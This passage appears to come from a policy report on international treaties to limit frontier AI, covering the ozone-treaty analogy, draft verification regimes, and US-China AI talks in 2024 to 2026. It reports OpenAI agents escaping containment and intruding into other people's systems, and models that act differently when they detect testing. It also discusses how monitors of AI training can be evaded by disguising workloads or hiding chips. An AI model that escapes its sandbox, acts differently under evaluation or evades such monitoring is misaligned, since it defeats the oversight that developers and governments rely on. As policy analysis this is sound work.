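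Sunstein (2011) offers a rival to Barrett's account in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, putting more weight on what the United States expected to gain and lose from each treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that controlling CFCs would benefit the country far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. In Olson's terms, the United States was a privileged group of one. Daniel Magraw replied that Sunstein's comparison plays down other differences between ozone depletion and climate change, and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide.

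The two accounts fit together fairly well. A favorable balance of costs and benefits explains why the United States pushed for a treaty, but not why countries with less to gain joined and stayed. Barrett also concedes that the starting conditions were unusually good. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. Because nobody had to apply the trade ban, and the fund arrived so soon after it, we can't tell how much each contributed to the treaty's success.

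### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

The treaty's hardest known test came from CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Countries had reported ending production by 2010, so the remaining emissions should have come only from old foam and refrigerators and slowly declined. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 metric tons, since 2012.

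The amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. The gas breaks down at a known rate, so the slower decline meant that someone was emitting more of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which placed the source in the north, and readings in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. The team traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

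The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 metric tons between 2018 and 2019, without trade sanctions. Exposure probably mattered more than punishment, because the government had promised to end production and had little reason to protect small foam companies that were breaking Chinese law.

The episode also shows how much the treaty depends on independent measurements of the air. The official reports had missed several years of illegal production, and scientists never fully located the source of the rest of the increase, because monitoring stations cover only part of the world. WMO has since warned that the network is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members agreed that more stations were important but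 could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because measured emissions still don't match the official reports. They settled on voluntary data-sharing and more research.

The protocol also has two weaknesses unrelated to cheating. It exempts substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that the assumption no longer holds. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Funding is also below the estimated need. The treaty's technical panel estimated that poorer countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but the members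 agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the CFC industry, frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies. These AI companies train their models mostly on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Negotiators could cover most frontier AI development by involving a few governments, as they did for CFCs in 1987.

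The biggest difference is probably that AI has no safe substitute. A refrigerator with another coolant still keeps food cold, and DuPont could sell the new coolant. Nobody can yet offer an AI model that is just as useful but unable to do harm, because skills such as hacking come largely from general ability. Moonshot's filtered Kimi model comes closest so far, but it kept most of its hacking skill. A treaty on a narrow danger, such as help with making biological weapons, would therefore have a better chance than one on AI capability as a whole. Barrett similarly proposes separate climate agreements for different gases and industries.

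Countries would also give up more by restraining AI than they did by phasing out CFCs. Spray cans worked nearly as well without CFCs, whereas a long delay to AI could postpone far larger benefits. In Barrett's kind of model, the more countries give up through restraint, the heavier the penalty or the bigger the payment outsiders need before they will join. AI's military value adds to what countries would give up. Many governments fear that a rival could gain an advantage in war by secretly developing AI, which none feared about CFCs, and they will be reluctant to let inspectors near their best AI models.

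Disagreement about the harm need not prevent a treaty. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established what was causing the Antarctic hole. The signatories agreed to a moderate cut and deepened it as the evidence came in. Ozone scientists, however, could settle the dispute by measuring chlorine and ozone in the same air. Better evidence may not bring governments together as quickly on advanced AI, because no single measurement would settle how likely people are to lose control of it.

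Secret AI development is also harder to detect than secret CFC production. CFC-11 mixes into air that scientists in other countries can sample, but a copied model leaves no such trace. A very large training run needs a data center and a lot of electricity, which outsiders may notice. Outsiders also exposed some of what OpenAI's agents had done, but only because the agents had reached other people's systems. They would have had no evidence to find if the model had stayed inside the company's own servers.

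Ozone protection depends on the sum of everyone's cuts, so several years of illegal foam-making did only limited damage. Preventing an AI catastrophe is closer to a weakest-link good, because one undetected defection could be enough to cause one. Since the harm could also come faster, an AI treaty would need to catch defectors much sooner than the ozone treaty did.

### Which devices could carry over

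Regular scientific assessment would be the easiest part of the ozone treaty to apply to AI, because governments can share an assessment without first agreeing on limits. Assessments would have to happen more often than every four years, and the assessors would need access to evidence that companies now keep private.

Adjustable limits would suit a fast-moving technology, but the Montreal Protocol's procedure is too slow. A tighter limit normally takes effect six months after members receive notice of it, whereas Anthropic kept models like Mythos Preview from the public for only nine weeks. An AI treaty's members would probably have to let a smaller technical body change some limits between meetings. They would also need a way to measure how dangerous a model is. Ozone negotiators could weight each gas by the damage it does, so that ten tons of CFC-115 count as six tons of CFC-11. Perplexity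 and computing power are much cruder measures of a model's danger.

Requiring a minimum level of participation before an AI treaty takes effect could reassure both the United States and China that neither would be restrained alone. Copying Montreal's two-thirds rule might not work, because if one country held more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, it could meet that part of the rule without its main rival. It would be better to require ratification by both countries by name, or to set the threshold so high that the treaty could not take effect without both of them.

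The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund would suit an AI agreement better than its grace period would. Rich countries could pay for security staff, testing and access to useful models in countries that agree to the rules, which would also address part of the complaint about fairness. Ten extra years of CFC use added a modest and predictable amount of damage, but the same delay in requiring safeguards on dangerous AI models could defeat the whole agreement. It would make sense to give countries extra time to set up a regulator or file reports, but not to put safeguards on a dangerous model.

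A trade ban would be the hardest measure to copy. Denying chips or cloud computing could put pressure on countries that have to import them, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and less on China as its own chip industry improves. China would also have reason to see such a ban as a continuation of American export controls. Montreal's members threatened countries that needed to trade with them, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the two countries that depend least on everyone else. Each would therefore need reasons besides trade to comply, and its own way to check that the other was complying.

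## Draft treaties to limit frontier AI: detecting and deterring a defector

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed plans for letting the United States and China check on each other. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The draft treaty has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and would impose a halt that could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign it, but a written draft lets readers examine what would happen to a country that cheated.

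### Who joins and who decides

Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the treaty. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. The other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment would take effect once the Council agreed on it, even if every other member objected.

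Scher and colleagues want only a few countries to have a say in changing the rules, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. But most members would then be bound by limits they had no vote on, unlike members of the ozone treaty.

### What the draft forbids

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as floating-point operations or FLOP.

| Training | Rule |
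|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved techniques and need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with open weights. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a general-purpose successor on the same scale.

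Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Under favorable conditions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, plus some overhead. The draft therefore counts linked clusters as one and bans research into training methods that work across many sites.

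Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell these chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Like the ozone trade ban, this would penalize countries for staying out, while countries that joined could get chips to use under supervision.

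### What happens to a violator

A member that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection, and if the Council approves, the host must open the suspected site within 24 hours. Members offer asylum to whistleblowers. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

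The Council's consensus rule for approving inspections is a weakness because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory and then block the penalty. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. With only two members on the Council, a request from either would have to be enough to start an inspection.

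The draft treaty's last protection against a cheating superpower is force. If a member has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, it may take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short, and the Council reviews the action afterward. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise after losing a data center.

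Countries that never joined and countries that leave face the same threat. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters. That might constrain a small country that imports its chips, but a superpower could refuse to comply.

### When the limits would end

Governments will also want to know how they could get out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight earlier agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found that none set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Finke then rated seven ways of deciding when to relax a limit on training:

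| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Has worked before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a member withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
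| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members choose the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke gives most weight to tracking the real danger, which favors preparedness. This includes safety research and plans for problems such as mass unemployment. But nobody has a good test for preparedness. One possible test is whether a capable model produces nothing harmful even when paid testers try to make it. In one trial, no single tester got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

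Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits at once and giving a new organization five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. This would let members respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

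This plan makes signing easier but cheating more attractive. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. A known end date also weakens the threat of retaliation as it approaches. Keeping the limits until members agreed to relax them would be safer, though fewer governments might sign. The notice periods involve a similar choice, since Finke's four months protects members from an outsider, while Scher and colleagues' twelve months protects them from the member that is leaving.

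### What inspectors could see

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into tracking new chips, monitoring declared chips and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

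Monitoring declared chips means telling training apart from the ordinary use of finished models. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a data center's power meter. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, five minutes of readings revealed at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

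The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples. Analyzing a full day of readings still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, and in small experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing. False alarms would be manageable, but at the full-day test's rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 compliant data centers would produce about one a day, and someone would have to investigate each alarm.

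Tests on real chips have been smaller. Kimpson and colleagues cite one in which a probe on a chip's power cables identified training with 97 percent accuracy. Another used the chips' own readings and reached 98.2 percent, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the operator disguised the hardest workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) adds measurements from an Nvidia H200, including some of training hidden inside declared work. None of these tests took place in a working frontier data center whose owner was trying to cheat.

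Inspectors could combine power readings with other checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping a coded record of all data entering and leaving a data center. The operator's declared work would later have to match that record. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge that within two years countries could jointly monitor everything passing through a data center's gates.

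Finding hidden chips is the hardest part of detecting a defector. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. In satellite images, cooling equipment can reveal data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. A program that searched such images found every data center above that size in its sample and none of the smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive features.

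Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that a 16-chip cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. This constant load would stand out on a home's meter and on most business meters, because businesses use less power when they close. British Columbia's electricity company has already used a similar method, comparing readings across its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing about as much power per site as such a cluster would draw, and it cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

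A cluster that shares a large business's supply is harder to spot. Parshall estimates that finding a network of them in the United States would often take about as many visits as the country's workplace-safety inspectors make, roughly 30,000 a year. Scher and colleagues would allow 20 challenge inspections per country per year, so national authorities would have to make nearly all of these visits.

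This arrangement can catch a company that is hiding chips from its government. It is much less useful when the government itself is hiding them, since it can control the electricity records and the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 could pass the 10²⁴ limit in a little over a day. The draft therefore answers the objection about secret projects when the cheater is private, but not when it is a superpower, unless spies or whistleblowers expose the project.

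### What inspectors could not see

Monitoring heat and power use cannot detect a better training method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

The draft responds by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. This monitoring would be intrusive but possible, because about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking compliance with such a ban, but ranks them only by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

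Events have also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In 2025, it was not obvious to Scher and colleagues that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so they let owners keep running those models on monitored chips. By November 2026, METR had concluded that AI was probably behind most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Besides checking whether chips were training a new model, inspectors would now have to know what existing models were working on, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is much harder. A research ban would still slow progress by cutting off funding, hiring and publication, but it answers the objection only as long as small groups using AI fail to find large improvements.

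### Lessons from nuclear inspectors

The closest working model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks that none of it goes into bombs. Many also let inspectors look for material they haven't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing the agency's practice of checking buildings against their plans, which could expose hidden rooms full of chips.

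AI chips resemble enriched uranium in being hard to make and possible to count, but a finished model is easy to copy.

The IAEA's experience with North Korea also shows that detection is not enough. The agency demanded a special inspection there after other countries supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea still left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its program despite sanctions. The world has survived that failure, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

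IAEA safeguards mainly apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the two countries leading in AI. The American–Soviet arms treaties are a better precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for thirteen years of inspections, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. But START allowed each side up to 6,000 deployed warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance of power, while one hidden AI project might change it completely.

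### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a less drastic approach in which a new international organization would certify that a country has adequate rules for civilian AI and enforces them. It would certify countries rather than companies, much as international bodies already audit how governments oversee aviation. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

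This plan doesn't require countries to agree on a halt, and it gives a government that wants export markets a reason to regulate its own companies. It works for ordinary safety rules and could include many countries. It would do less about a secret project, because a country with good laws can still hide a laboratory, and it excludes military AI. The import ban would also be harder to enforce now that so many companies use AI, since customs officers can't tell from a car part which model helped design it. Like any trade ban on AI, it would put the least pressure on the United States and China.

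### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every country knows this, none would try. Hendrycks et al. say they are describing incentives that governments already have and are not calling for attacks.

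The threat of sabotage can deter a superpower from defecting, which trade limits can't easily do. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that this deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to stop it. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to destroying data centers. Without inspections, a government would have to choose targets based on uncertain intelligence, and it might attack a harmless data center or miss the dangerous one.

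*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat can deter leaders only if they believe it, and that progress in chips and algorithms will probably make the arrangement temporary. As projects need less hardware, rivals have fewer large targets to hit. The paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of war, so the threat of sabotage may still be better than nothing.

The protective actions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty are a form of deterrence by sabotage, with rules about evidence, warning and when to stop. Inspections would make the threat of sabotage less dangerous by reducing the chance of a mistaken attack.

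### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A treaty that tracks chips and researchers, and perhaps lets foreign governments switch chips off, would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That is a good answer for anyone who expects the race to succeed and the winners to stay in control, but it doesn't explain why two governments should hold all the votes. The draft could give other members a vote on amendments without slowing inspections.

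Signatories would also give up whatever benefits better AI would have brought. Scher and colleagues point out that people could keep using existing models and developing specialized ones, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify giving up the rest. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 percent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-surpassing AI at 10 percent or more. The argument works for a government that shares their estimate, but one that thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably refuse to sign.

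Such a government might accept a higher limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest ceiling would forgo fewer benefits and be much easier to police. Parshall calculates that a violator who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would need about 20,000 H100s, and that only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to disguise them, so inspectors could visit every site. But that ceiling would allow far more capable models from the start, and if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, training that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

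## The US–China talks, 2024 to 2026

Every plan for a treaty on frontier AI depends on the United States and China, but the two governments have held few official talks about it. By late 2026, they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit the development of any model.

### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans brought technical experts and wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese sent mainly diplomats, who objected to American export controls.

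Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. American officials regarded the controls as a national security matter that did not belong in safety talks. Chinese officials saw little reason to help with safety while the United States was trying to hold back their AI industry. The two sides held no second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

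The US and Chinese leaders reached one understanding, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easier to agree on than general limits on AI, because a government that lets software control its nuclear weapons endangers itself as well as its enemy. The understanding does not provide for inspections or apply to the models that companies build.

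### From Beijing to Washington

Talks resumed under President Trump. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Learning something at each meeting would give either government a reason to attend the next one, but each will also try to learn more than it reveals.

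The new talks began in September, on the weekend before Xi visited Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

AI was therefore on the same agenda as tariffs. In October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would next meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). Trade negotiators can bargain across several subjects, which the diplomats in Geneva could not easily do. But a trade dispute could also halt the AI talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027.

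The Washington summit ended on September 25 with two commitments on AI, a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
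| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two versions may mean the same thing. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference could matter in an emergency, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. If an ordinary AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's computers, the two governments might disagree about whether the channel covered the incident.

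Neither text mentions limits on models, inspections or penalties. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

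### The exchange due in November

The two sides wanted to discuss somewhat different things in November. Chinese officials involved in the negotiations said that time had been short in September and that they planned to take up specific problems at the next exchange. This account comes from 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It listed three possible subjects:

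- The two countries could agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side fails to report.
- They could place AI in a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

In a speech in New York on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts. Bessent did not announce that a session had taken place, but he said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

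It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for November. Neither side appears to have published a list of participants or any results.

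Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, so officials could count that as the exchange. But their meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and they also had trade and Iran to discuss. They would have had little time to work out rules for reporting incidents.

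Accounts of what they agreed also differ. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to major operations. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

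The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific.

Even an agreed rule would be hard to verify. An officer is "involved" in approving a target whether they study the evidence first or press a button two seconds after a computer recommends it, and foreign observers could rarely tell which had happened.

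Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. That meeting could produce a bilateral result, but a G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely because the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology.

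### What a warning can do

The channel's main use would be to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI agents from a Chinese company break into an American electricity company. American officials see an intrusion from China and think there is a 30 percent chance that it is deliberate. They also believe that China would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 20 percent of attacks. A warning would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to about 10 percent.

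Silence, however, would raise it to about 63 percent. Once a channel exists, a government that doesn't use it looks guilty, although it may not know what has happened. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its agents' intrusions in 2026. The channel could therefore make a crisis worse unless companies find accidents quickly and report them to their governments.

False warnings are another danger. If a government sent warnings as often after attacks as after accidents, the other side could not use a warning to tell which had happened. Technical details would help because the other government could check them against its own evidence, and defenders could use them to repair the flaw that the agents had used.

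But the two governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. The AI channel does not yet have a similar definition of which incidents require notification.

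The hotline did not limit weapons. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s, and separate treaties set the eventual limits, which each side could check by satellite. A hotline is also useless if the other side doesn't answer, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

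The AI channel has the same limits when used against defection. It relies on each government to report itself, and a government that was secretly racing would have no reason to do so. If a secret training run caused no accident, there would be nothing to report. The channel therefore does little to raise the chance of catching a deliberate defector, and restraint in a repeated race depends on that chance.

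It could still build some of the trust that an assurance game requires. After several years of prompt and accurate warnings, each side would have more reason to think the other was careful. But honesty about accidents is weak evidence that a country is holding back on development.

In his Caixin essay, Abiri argues that reporting helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's agenda also included testing before release, so such requirements may be easier to discuss than limits on training.

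### How much to discuss

American specialists disagree more about how much the talks should attempt than about whether to hold them. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan did not think these exchanges would immediately require binding restraints. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander also favor a modest technical exchange.

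One of Sheehan's examples was how to build sandboxes that really contain a model. This is a good place to start because the escapes at OpenAI gave both governments reason to want better containment, and containment work is easy to separate from capability research.

Asked at the same event whether arms control was a suitable framework, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, replied, "The short answer is no." He suggested discussing standards and principles instead, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. Unlike the ozone negotiators, American and Chinese officials have no measure of danger that both accept. Agreeing on one would be a useful task for technical experts.

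Not all Chinese views are more cautious. Yuyuan Tantian's proposals went further than Chan's piecemeal approach, with deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could move faster than Washington and build trust on a small scale first. California has authority over many leading American developers, but it can't commit the federal government or its intelligence agencies.

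A more ambitious proposal, often called "chips for safety", would have the United States loosen its export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment have rejected the idea, although export controls did help to stall the Geneva talks. The ozone treaty succeeded partly because rich countries paid poorer ones to comply, but that money went to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas chips would increase China's capacity to build the models that the agreement was meant to make safer.

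The exchange would also be uneven, because China could break its promises the day after delivery and keep using the chips for years. The United States could deliver the chips in stages or require China to keep them in inspected data centers, but either arrangement would need inspections that neither country has accepted. Linking chips to safety could even make safety harder to discuss, since each government would have a reason to withhold cooperation it wanted anyway in order to get more in return.

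China may not offer much for the chips either. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one Chinese companies could buy under license. They had ordered few, he said, because China was trying to build its own. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If so, China is giving up performance now to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

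So far, the talks have continued without such a bargain. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls again on November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, but Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety. The dispute over controls had helped to stop the talks in 2024, and nobody can say how many more rounds of controls they would withstand.

### The dispute over copied models

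The two countries also disagree about whether Chinese companies have been taking what American companies paid to develop. On September 8, less than two weeks before the first AI dialogue, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

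A company can reproduce some of a stronger model's skills without repeating all the research by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended the technique as standard practice.

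It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The gap has certainly narrowed. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Those figures don't show how much of the progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese companies' own research, and the gap in practical work may be larger than the gap in scores.

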